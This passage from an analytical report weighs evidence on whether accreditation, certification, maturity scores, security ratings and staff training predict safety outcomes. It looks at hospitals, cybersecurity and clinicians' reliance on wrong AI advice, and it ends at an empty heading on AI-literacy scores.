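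At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 applicants were going to have an incident, the program would flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 others. That is much better than the stronger assessment in the earlier invented example, which caught 35 and wrongly refused 190. A real regulator might not do as well, because the test relied on incidents in public databases, and the organizations listed there may differ from those whose break-ins don't become public. Attackers' methods have also changed since 2014.

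Later studies of commercial ratings support the same conclusion. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* used scores from BitSight, which sells security ratings, and covered 3,528 hospital-years. Hospitals with low ratings had a 14% to 33% chance of a breach in a given year. In the study by Angst and colleagues, which covered 2005 to 2013, only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in an average year, so neither figure should serve as a general estimate of hospitals' risk. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* describes a much larger comparison. Marsh McLennan matched BitSight's data on 365,000 organizations with its own records of incidents and claims, and found that 14 of BitSight's measures were correlated with incidents. Marsh McLennan chose the methods itself, but both companies make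 money from this kind of assessment.

Outside measurement has two advantages over a questionnaire. The organization can't improve the result by giving a better answer, and the assessor can repeat the measurement every week, which would help if the differences between organizations don't last. Its weakness is limited coverage. A scan might reveal that a hospital neglects its servers, and such a hospital may neglect its AI systems too, but a hospital could get a good scan result even if its staff ignored sepsis alerts.

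### What happens when someone checks

Outside audits have shown that a regulator who assumes organizations follow required security practices can be wrong about most of them. US law requires health organizations to analyze the risks to patients' data. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites federal audits from 2016 and 2017 in which 86% of the organizations had not done an in-depth risk analysis and 94% fell short of what the auditors expected on managing risk.

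Unlike the maternity-care study, which found discrepancies at 46% of hospitals, the audits didn't compare each organization's own score with the auditor's, so they don't measure how much organizations exaggerate. They do show that checking doesn't automatically produce a useful gate. If 94% of applicants fail, a regulator who sees only pass or fail must either refuse nearly everyone or ignore the result. The auditor would need to record how badly each organization fell short, and researchers would then have to find out whether the worst ones had more breaches.

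The same checks matter for defense contractors, because the Pentagon is relying partly on their self-assessments while it reviews its program. A contractor that counts a half-finished five-point requirement as met raises its score from 105 to the maximum of 110 and passes instead of failing.

### Digital maturity and patient harm

HIMSS, a health technology association, runs EMRAM, a maturity model that scores hospitals' use of electronic records from 0 to 7. Its top levels require a visit from outside assessors. At level 0, a hospital hasn't installed and connected all of its main systems, such as its laboratory and pharmacy systems. At levels 6 and 7, at least 95% of staff use advanced functions, including computerized order entry and bar-code scanning, in which a nurse scans the patient and the drug before giving it.

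*Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) compared EMRAM levels with the safety grades, from A to F, that the Leapfrog Group gives US hospitals. The study covered 1,026 hospitals in 2019, 162 at level 6 or 7 and 864 at level 0. After adjustment for size, ownership, location and teaching status, the odds of a better grade were 3.25 times as high at the top levels as at level 0 (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 4.55). The ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 30% of level 0 hospitals earned an A, about 58% of similar hospitals at the top levels would.

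That is still a big difference, but part of it comes from double counting. Leapfrog's grade gives credit for order entry and bar-code scanning, which EMRAM requires at the top, so hospitals at levels 6 and 7 were bound to do better on both. The grade also rewards practices such as safety leadership and planning for nurse staffing, and the mature hospitals had about 3.5 times the odds of a full score on each of those. These items don't simply duplicate EMRAM's, but they are process measures too.

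The study also excluded hospitals at levels 1 to 5. There were fewer than 20 of them, because hospitals typically score 0 at first and don't return for another assessment until they expect to reach level 6. The study therefore can't show whether a hospital gets safer as it moves from level 2 to level 3. It also compared hospitals that chose to prepare for an inspection with hospitals that mostly didn't, and it didn't adjust for money or the quality of management, either of which could produce both good software and good care.

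Staff of HIMSS and the Leapfrog Group, the two organizations whose scores the study compares, helped write it, although the paper declares no conflicts of interest. HIMSS benefits if hospitals believe that a high EMRAM level makes patients safer.

The study does, however, report 14 kinds of patient harm separately from the grade. These have no overlap with EMRAM's requirements, and they are the best evidence in the paper. Seven of them appear as ratios:

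| Type of harm | Rate at level 0 compared with levels 6 and 7 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infection from a central line | 21% higher | 2% to 42% higher |
| Infection after surgery | 12% higher | 6% lower to 33% higher |
| *C. difficile* infection | 10% higher | 1% lower to 22% higher |
| MRSA infection | 8% higher | 9% lower to 29% higher |
| Falls and injuries | 2% lower | 17% lower to 16% higher |
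| Urinary infection from a catheter | 10% lower | 22% lower to 5% higher |
| Object left in the body after surgery | 27% lower | 61% lower to 35% higher |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Snowdon and colleagues describe it as a 21% lower rate at the mature hospitals, but the rate is 21% higher at level 0, which makes the rate at the top levels about 17% lower.

The study reports the other seven types of harm as differences in the number of cases. Three of these differences were statistically significant, and Snowdon and colleagues report that all three favored the mature hospitals. They were tiny, at about 6 fewer pressure ulcers, 7 fewer accidental cuts during surgery and 1 fewer collapsed lung per 100,000 patients discharged. For deaths among surgical patients with treatable complications, the most serious outcome in the study, the estimate also favored the mature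 hospitals but was too imprecise to rule out a difference in the other direction. The paper's tables label these comparisons "advanced vs underdeveloped", so a positive number would normally mean more harm at the mature hospitals, but the direction given here follows the paper's explanation of its results.

Mature hospitals did better on 10 of the 14 measures, and 4 of the differences were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. So the difference may well be real, but much smaller and less consistent than the odds ratio of 3.25 suggests. The paper's conclusion that mature hospitals had "reduced infection rates" is true of only one of the five kinds of infection.

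The scale would be a very crude safety gate. A regulator who required level 6 would have refused 84% of the hospitals in the study. The hospitals it admitted would have had about a sixth fewer central-line infections than those it refused, but no clear advantage on most other kinds of harm. The study also did not examine whether the mature hospitals handled alerts or predictive models any better, which is what a regulator of clinical AI would most want the score to predict.

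## Certification and accreditation compared with outcomes

Unlike a maturity level, a certificate usually records only that an organization passed. Hospitals have been accredited for decades, so researchers have compared deaths and readmissions at accredited hospitals with those at others. Nobody can make that comparison yet for hospitals certified in their use of AI, because the Joint Commission issued its first such certificate only in July 2026.

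### The Joint Commission's AI certificate

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026. It is voluntary, and Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that organizations can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them. The program certifies the organization and no AI product. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas:

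- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating how safely and effectively AI tools perform
- transparency, education and training

An assessor could check some of this easily. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives the example of a written policy on which uses of AI the hospital permits and prohibits. Ken Grubbs, who heads the Joint Commission's certification work, told Healthcare Dive that a hospital should have some kind of register of the AI products it uses and track changes to it. A hospital needs to know that it still runs version 1 of Epic's sepsis model before it can decide to replace it.

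Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the guidance behind the certification, goes further by advising hospitals to ask vendors whether they will tune or validate a tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to keep testing their tools after launch, for example by comparing outputs with known values, and to check most often the tools that influence clinical decisions. This advice fits the sepsis studies, where the same model needed very different settings at different hospitals.

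The guidance also recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI safety incidents to an independent organization, without revealing which hospital was involved. Anonymity should encourage reporting, but it would also prevent researchers from using the shared reports to find out whether certified hospitals have fewer incidents than others.

The Joint Commission deliberately left many decisions to the applicant. It first considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but its digital chief, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that in some small hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. Hospitals also decide which tools their AI committee should review. This flexibility keeps certification open to small hospitals, whereas requiring many specialists would exclude rural hospitals however safe they were. The drawback is that two certified hospitals may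 have very different arrangements. For example, only one of them might have a nurse on duty at night to answer sepsis alerts.

An older program shows how such an assessment can run. The Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2024) covers a certificate for hospitals that reuse patient data, including for training algorithms. The hospital gets 30 days' notice before its first review. One reviewer then spends one day on it, by video call:

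1. The hospital's leaders give a half-hour presentation on their approach.
2. The reviewer reads policies on subjects such as removing patients' identities and validating algorithms, and discusses them with staff.
3. The hospital shows slides of its own monitoring data and explains what it did in response.
4. The reviewer examines at least three personnel files for training and experience.
5. The reviewer reports any failings to the hospital's leaders.

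The agenda has no session in which the reviewer tests an algorithm. The AI certification's review may be more demanding, but if it follows the same pattern, it will mostly assess documents and what staff say about them. A small team can run the Leapfrog test of drug warnings in half a day, so an assessor with a full day could include at least one such test.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced on July 29 that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's certification for responsible health AI. The announcement describes the network's safeguards and staff training but gives no figures on errors or patient harm. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the network's medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years. If other early applicants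 had done the same, certified hospitals will look safer than the rest even if certification does not improve safety.

Other accreditors have followed. URAC accredited three companies in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Ten sites are far too few to show a difference in patient harm, but they might be enough to show whether facilities that do well in the assessment also do well when their software is tested on images with known diagnoses.

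### Accredited hospitals and state-inspected hospitals

To receive payments from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, a hospital must pass one of two kinds of inspection. About three-quarters of hospitals pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and the rest have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups using more than 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over at 3,337 privately accredited hospitals and 1,063 inspected by the state. The results below adjust for patients' age, illnesses and poverty and for each hospital's size, location, ownership and teaching status.

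| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference at accredited hospitals (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 points lower (0.1 to 0.8 lower) |
| Deaths, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | None (0.3 lower to 0.3 higher) |
| Readmissions, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 points lower (0.4 to 1.3 lower) |
| Readmissions, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points higher (1.2 lower to 1.6 higher) |

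Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which slightly overstates their result. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which would count as significant in most studies. It missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set in advance because they were making four main comparisons. The data are compatible with no difference, but they suggest a small one, of about one fewer death per 250 admissions at accredited hospitals. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars against 3.2.

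Even if the difference in deaths is real, accreditation would make a poor gate. A regulator who closed every hospital without it would close 24% of the hospitals in the study. Those hospitals had only about 4% of the admissions, so moving their patients to accredited hospitals would lower the overall death rate by about 0.02 percentage points at best. Nearly three-quarters of the unaccredited hospitals are "critical access" hospitals, very small ones in remote areas, so some patients would die on the longer journey to an accredited hospital.

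In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column in the American College of Surgeons' bulletin, Pellegrini (2019) makes the case for the accreditors. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records that Lam and colleagues used don't show how sick each patient was. Accredited hospitals may therefore have had sicker patients than the adjustment allowed for, which would hide some of their advantage. Pellegrini adds that small hospitals rarely perform four of the six types of surgery, so the surgical result depends almost entirely on hip replacements.

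The point about surgery is good. The point about size is fair, but he overstates it when he writes that the difference "eliminates any chance of valid results". The study included 1,216 accredited hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, alongside 987 state-inspected ones. That is plenty to compare small accredited hospitals with small state-inspected ones, which would have been more convincing than adjusting for size across the whole group. There is also a bias in the other direction. Ashish Jha, a co-author of the study, told reporters that wealthy hospitals are more likely to choose the Joint Commission and that people expect them to have better outcomes (Advisory Board, 2018). If so, some of the accredited hospitals' small advantage may come from their wealth.

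Pellegrini then uses the same comparison to argue that accreditation saves lives. He writes that, for the more than 3 million patients with medical conditions, the results mean 12,000 fewer deaths at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. That figure is 0.4% of 3 million, and the study's confidence interval gives a range of 3,000 to 24,000. The estimate assumes that accreditation caused the whole difference, and it is unsupported if the two groups are too different to compare.

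### When the comparison group is also inspected

These data cannot show whether inspection works, because both groups of hospitals were inspected. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of patients would die at uninspected hospitals, and that either kind of inspection lowers this to 10.5%. A study comparing accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones would find no difference, although inspection was saving 15 lives per 1,000 patients. State inspectors may even visit more often than the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues describe state visits as annual and unannounced, while the Joint Commission visits every 18 to 36 months.

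*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) has the same limitation. It compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a newer competitor, on 24 official measures that included infections, complications, deaths and readmissions. Only the death rate among heart failure patients differed significantly, at 11.1% in the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7% in DNV's. In 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The study didn't adjust for other differences between the two groups of hospitals, although the official measures already allow for how sick patients are. It is reasonable evidence that a regulator can learn very little about a large hospital's safety from which accreditor the hospital chose.

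Lam's result doesn't prove that AI certification won't work. Lam compared hospitals with two kinds of inspector, whereas a hospital without an AI certificate may have had no outside review of its AI at all, so the gap between certified and uncertified hospitals could be larger. The result does show that the Joint Commission's general accreditation has no clear link with survival, despite the organization's decades of experience and dominant position in the market.

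### Studies that favor accreditation

Accreditation looks better in studies that measure process. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, found that accredited hospitals gave the recommended care for common diseases more often and improved more between 2004 and 2008. Several of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, but the result is still believable, because accreditors emphasize these measures, and Lam and colleagues describe the advantage as marginal.

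Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. They rated 20 of the studies of patients' clinical outcomes good or fair in quality. Of these, 15 favored accreditation, 5 found no effect and none found harm. In the Joint Commission's own review, which Pellegrini cites, 79% of 170 articles favored accreditation or certification.

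These counts are weaker evidence than they look. A before-and-after study of one hospital counts as much as a comparison of 4,400 hospitals. Of the 76 studies in the review by Hussein and colleagues, 21 covered a single hospital and only one was a randomized trial. A hospital preparing for accreditation has usually decided to improve in other ways too, and a hospital where nothing improved has less reason to publish. The "clinical outcomes" also included length of stay, which was consistently shorter with accreditation. Shorter stays save money and may be good for patients, but they aren't the same as fewer deaths. Hussein and colleagues found the results on deaths and infections too contradictory for a firm conclusion, and they found no link between accreditation and readmissions. The review lists Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation board among its affiliations.

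The most useful studies for someone designing a gate come from Denmark, and compared hospitals that had all gone through the same national assessment but met its standards to different degrees. Lam and colleagues summarize one that covered 31 hospitals. Patients at fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality and shorter stays than those at partially accredited ones, with no difference in urgent readmissions. Hussein and colleagues describe further results that agree with these, including higher mortality at hospitals whose compliance stayed low. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a study of heart attack patients, also discusses the Danish work and reports similar results of its own.

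This design removes one kind of selection effect, because no hospital is in the better group merely for having chosen to apply. Others remain, since a well-managed hospital will probably meet more standards and lose fewer patients whether or not the standards help. Another Danish study suggests that something like this is happening. According to Lam and colleagues, it found that accreditation brought no larger improvement in care for patients with stroke, heart failure or ulcers. Compliance may therefore be a fair sign of a good hospital even if it doesn't improve care.

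The Danish results also suggest that a regulator should keep the grades. The studies found their difference between hospitals that met the standards fully and those that met them partly, which a record of "assessed" would have hidden. The Joint Commission's reviewers already write down each failing they find, at least in the health data program. If the AI reviews produce similar lists, researchers could later compare the number and seriousness of the failings with what happened to patients. They would learn much more from this than from comparing hospitals with and without the certificate.

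### The week the inspectors come

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared each hospital with itself. The Joint Commission doesn't tell hospitals which week its inspectors will arrive, so patients admitted that week should be much like those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. The staff and equipment are also the same. If the death rate changes, it is probably because people behave differently when inspectors are present.

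The study covered Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspection weeks, and the adjusted difference was 0.49 points, or about one fewer death per 200 admissions. Lam and colleagues note that mortality returned to its previous level after the inspections.

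The overall effect is small, and its lower limit is close to zero. The larger drop at teaching hospitals is harder to dismiss, although researchers who divide hospitals into groups will sometimes find a large effect in one group by chance. Billing records can't show what staff did differently. Staff may have washed their hands more often, checked drug orders more carefully or been less distracted.

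The finding is some of the best evidence that inspection can save lives, since it doesn't depend on which hospitals chose to be accredited. But the benefit lasted only about as long as the visit, which also means that inspectors see a hospital at its best. If staff can improve their performance for a week without warning, they can probably improve it more with the 30 days' notice that the Joint Commission gives before a first health data review.

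An assessor can get around this with an AI system, though not with a ward, because the software can record every alert and what staff did about it. Suppose nurses answer 60% of sepsis alerts within half an hour in an ordinary month and 90% in the week of a review. An assessor who watches them work that week will see the 90%, but would find the 60% in the records of three randomly chosen weeks from the previous year. The assessor would also need to look at what staff did after answering the alerts, because a steady number of completed checks can hide a drop in what staff do next, as it did at the children's hospital in Michigan.

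### Cyber Essentials and the 92% claim

Supporters of certification in computer security often quote a much larger effect. The British government says that organizations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme it backs, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers five basic precautions: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and malware protection. For the standard certificate, an organization fills in a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. An assessor also tests the systems for the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus.

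If the certificate caused the 92% reduction in claims, its effect would be far larger than any in the hospital studies, and surprisingly large compared with the other insurance data. A 92% reduction means that organizations without the controls claim 12.5 times as often as those with them. In Marsh McLennan's comparison of security questionnaires with incidents, the largest ratio for any single precaution was 5.58, and most were nearer 2. Five precautions together could have a larger effect than one, but the effects measured by those separate ratios already overlap.

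A difference in insurance claims is hard to interpret without knowing who is in the comparison group and how many attacks lead to claims. Small British organizations that certify their whole business can get free cyber insurance with the certificate. An organization that gets its policy this way may forget it has one, and may have less to lose than a company that bought its own. The following figures are invented and assume that the certificate prevents no attacks.

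| Per 1,000 policies | Insurance bought separately | Free with the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that cause a loss | 40, mostly at larger companies | 20, at smaller companies |
| Share of those attacks that lead to a claim | 80% | 20% |
| Claims | 32 | 4 |

The certified organizations make 88% fewer claims here because they are smaller and seldom use their insurance. The free policies could also make the certificate look worse than it is if someone counted claims per organization instead of per policy, because many uncertified organizations would have no insurance and could make no claims.

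Self-selection adds to the problem, because an organization that seeks a security certificate probably has someone who cares about security, as the Israeli firms that followed their government's directive probably did. To interpret the 92%, a regulator would need to compare the number of successful attacks at certified and uncertified organizations of the same size and industry, with the same insurance.

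The British government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme relied largely on surveys and interviews. These can show whether certified organizations feel better protected and understand the risks better, but they are weak evidence of how many breaches the scheme prevents, because an organization that has just paid for a certificate has reason to think well of it, and one that has been hacked may not know. The government could get a much better estimate by offering free certification to a large, randomly chosen group of small companies and comparing their breaches over two years with those of similar companies that weren't chosen.

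### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies the same idea to AI in any industry. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organization uses to control its AI. An outside auditor who grants the certificate confirms that the organization has such a system and uses it, but not that any model is accurate or that few people have come to harm.

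Both developers and deployers can get this certificate, and a buyer can easily confuse a developer's certificate with a deployer's. Net Health (2026), which sells software to health care providers, announced its own in June 2026. A clinic that buys the software learns something about how Net Health works, but the certificate gives a regulator no information about the clinic, which might ignore the software's warnings or switch them off. A certificate can also cover only part of an organization, so a regulator would need to check that it includes the department that will run the system.

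The nearest outcome evidence concerns an older, related standard, ISO 9001, which sets general requirements for managing quality. DNV requires the hospitals it accredits to meet that standard, and Kayfes counted only DNV hospitals that held the ISO 9001 certificate. They did not perform significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the Joint Commission's hospitals on any of the 24 measures. The certificate may still be useful, because the Joint Commission's hospitals had also been through a demanding inspection. But it didn't visibly improve patient safety beyond accreditation, so there's no strong reason to assume that an ISO certificate for managing AI would.

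A better test would follow deployers that use the same AI product for the same purpose and compare the error and incident rates of those with and without the certificate. It would start before the certified deployers applied, to check whether their rates were already lower.

### Who pays the assessor

In nearly all these schemes, the applicant pays for its own assessment. Advisory Board puts the average price of a Joint Commission inspection in 2015 at about $18,000. An accreditor that fails a hospital may lose a customer, since the hospital can go to DNV or ask for a state inspection instead. Accreditors also advise hospitals on how to prepare, so they are partly judging the results of their own advice.

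Whether this leads to false passes depends on how much a false pass would cost the accreditor. Suppose a hospital would pay for four more inspections if it passes, worth $72,000 at the 2015 price, and would leave if it fails. Suppose also that a wrongly passed hospital has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that people blame on the accreditor. On money alone, the accreditor does better by passing a hospital that should fail, unless the scandal would cost it more than $7.2 million. A large, well-known accreditor might well lose that much, but a small audit firm that can close and reopen under another name would not.

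The Joint Commission has a lot to lose by selling its AI certificates, and nothing suggests that it does, but commercial pressure can still affect its standards. Grubbs told Healthcare Dive that the Joint Commission asked organizations how burdensome the draft AI requirements would be and made changes in response. That was sensible, since it wanted to include small hospitals. But the organizations it consulted were future customers, who would all prefer a certificate that was easier to get. Patients might have preferred stricter requirements, but they had less at stake in any single rule and less reason to reply.

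In one documented failure, TRUSTe sold seals certifying that websites' handling of personal data met its standards, and it promised to recheck each site every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The websites kept displaying their seals, so visitors couldn't tell which sites TRUSTe had rechecked. The accusations against Delve are more serious because they involve invented evidence, but they remain allegations.

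The experiment in Gujarat showed that a regulator can change these incentives, and an AI certification scheme could copy most of its design. Hospitals would pay into a common fund, the fund would assign the assessor, and a second assessor would repeat a random sample of the reviews. The repeat reviews would also show whether two competent assessors reach the same verdict on the same hospital. If they often disagree, the certificate can't predict much about patient outcomes, however honest the assessors are.

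## Trials and audits of staff competence

The Joint Commission's health data reviewers check personnel files, which can show what courses someone has completed but not what they know or whether they catch a system's mistakes. A nurse could complete a course on a sepsis alarm, correctly explain what a score of 60 means, and still forward every alert on a night shift without examining the patient.

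Completed training is easier to measure than knowledge or performance, and deployers can differ widely in how many of their staff have it. *Nurses' AI training acceptance and tool usage* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 591 nurses at three hospitals in western China. At one hospital, 126 of 184 nurses (68%) had received AI training. At another, 26 of 229 had (11%), and at the third nobody had. (The paper's text gives 83% and 17% for the first two, but those are each hospital's share of all the trained nurses.) At the second hospital, 115 nurses had used AI tools at work, so at least 89 of them had no AI training. A regulator could rank these hospitals by training, but the survey didn't measure mistakes, so it can't show whether the ranking is related to safety.

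### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

The best evidence on completed training comes from computer security. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center randomly assigned each employee to a control group or one of four training groups, and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month. Employees in the training groups who clicked the link saw a page that told them about their mistake and explained how to spot such emails. Each training group got a different version, which was either a fixed page or an interactive quiz, with content that was either generic or adapted to the email that had fooled them. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

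Training helped slightly. Averaged across the ten emails, about 12% of trained employees clicked, compared with just under 14% of the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%) after adjustment for the email, the month and past clicks. If an attacker emailed ten employees, and each decided independently, training would lower the chance of at least one click from about 77% to 72%.

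The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A regulator who asks deployers to report their click rates would therefore have to choose the emails, because otherwise the same hospital could report 2% or 31% with the same staff.

The effect was small partly because few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. The trial therefore tested training as employers usually deliver it, and people who pay attention might learn more.

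Employees also had to take a separate security course every year, and about 84% were up to date at any given time. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked on phishing links. That part of the study was not randomized. It also excluded anyone who had never been assigned the course, so it can't show that the course is worse than no course. But it suggests that an auditor learns very little from the share of staff who are up to date, which is the easiest thing for a security audit to count.

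### Better results for training

Some results from the same trial look better. Employees who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than employees who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who finish may simply be more careful, but they think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because employees who finished the fixed page did no better than those who didn't. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Employees had to answer every question to finish the interactive session but only had to click a button to finish the fixed page, so finishing the interactive session may be a stronger sign of a careful person.

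They also describe earlier research with mixed results. In laboratory studies, volunteers who spent several minutes on training became better at spotting phishing. Siadati and colleagues reported a benefit among 19,000 employees of one company, but their study had no randomized control group. In a trial with 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that trained employees did worse. In a later, smaller study, they found a small improvement, but employees who only received emails warning them of the consequences of failing again improved just as much. The training may help mostly by reminding employees that phishing exists.

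Kweon and colleagues compared organizations, as a safety gate must. Among 7,089 in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, but they probably also had more time for everything else, which could explain the difference. The same problem affects Marsh McLennan's insurance data, in which companies that didn't send staff fake phishing emails had incidents 1.76 times as often as those that did. If the emails caused that whole difference, they would prevent about 43% of all incidents. In a San Diego trial, the training attached to such emails cut clicks by about an eighth, and phishing is only one way to break in. The control group also received the emails, so the trial can't rule out that the emails themselves keep people alert. Still, the insurance figure probably reflects mostly other differences between companies that send the emails and those that don't.

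Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies and found that training changes knowledge and attitudes more than it changes behavior. The effect on knowledge and attitudes was 1.02 standard deviations, enough for the average trained person to outscore about 85% of untrained people. The effect on behavior was 0.36, enough to outscore about 64%. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Prümmer as saying that trainers have become "extremely good" at changing knowledge and attitudes but not behavior. That is a little too pessimistic, because the 95% confidence interval for behavior runs from −0.09 to 0.80, a range that includes both no benefit and a large one. Still, a regulator who sees staff do well in an exam after a course shouldn't assume that their work has improved as much.

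Dornheim and Zarnekow (2023), in *Determining cybersecurity culture maturity and deriving verifiable improvement measures*, note that companies often use annual training and fake phishing emails to satisfy auditors, and argue that neither shows whether behavior is improving. They instead propose a maturity score based on a 23-question survey in which employees rate their agreement with statements about security. The score therefore measures attitudes, which seem easier to change than behavior.

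### Professionals who received wrong AI advice

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically still made more mistakes when a language model's advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

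| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

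The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. They lost 14 points on the overall score, but untrained physicians might have lost 28, or the same 14. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether partly faulty advice is worse than no advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, but all 60 physicians in it had received AI training too.

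*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also get AI-literacy training. But the training might help them make better use of good advice without helping them catch any more bad advice.

Experience in the task itself is more clearly linked to resisting wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

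| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An auditor who tested these radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would have found almost no difference between them. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. These percentages won't carry over to a working hospital, where AI errors are probably rarer than 12 in 40 and radiologists who know a product well may treat it differently.

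Other experiments also found that wrong AI output misleads people less when they have more expertise. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI gave a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that senior trainees in breast imaging were much less likely than junior ones to follow a misleading estimate, but only 20 trainees took part. An auditor should therefore ask whether the people who review a system's output could do the task without it, because a short course on AI can't replace years of experience at the task.

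Warnings don't seem to be enough to stop staff from relying on bad AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Staff skill also affects the quality of the system's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With only five patients, one mistake changes the score a lot. Still, an auditor who tested the same AI on a library of good images would have missed this variation.

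### AI-literacy scores

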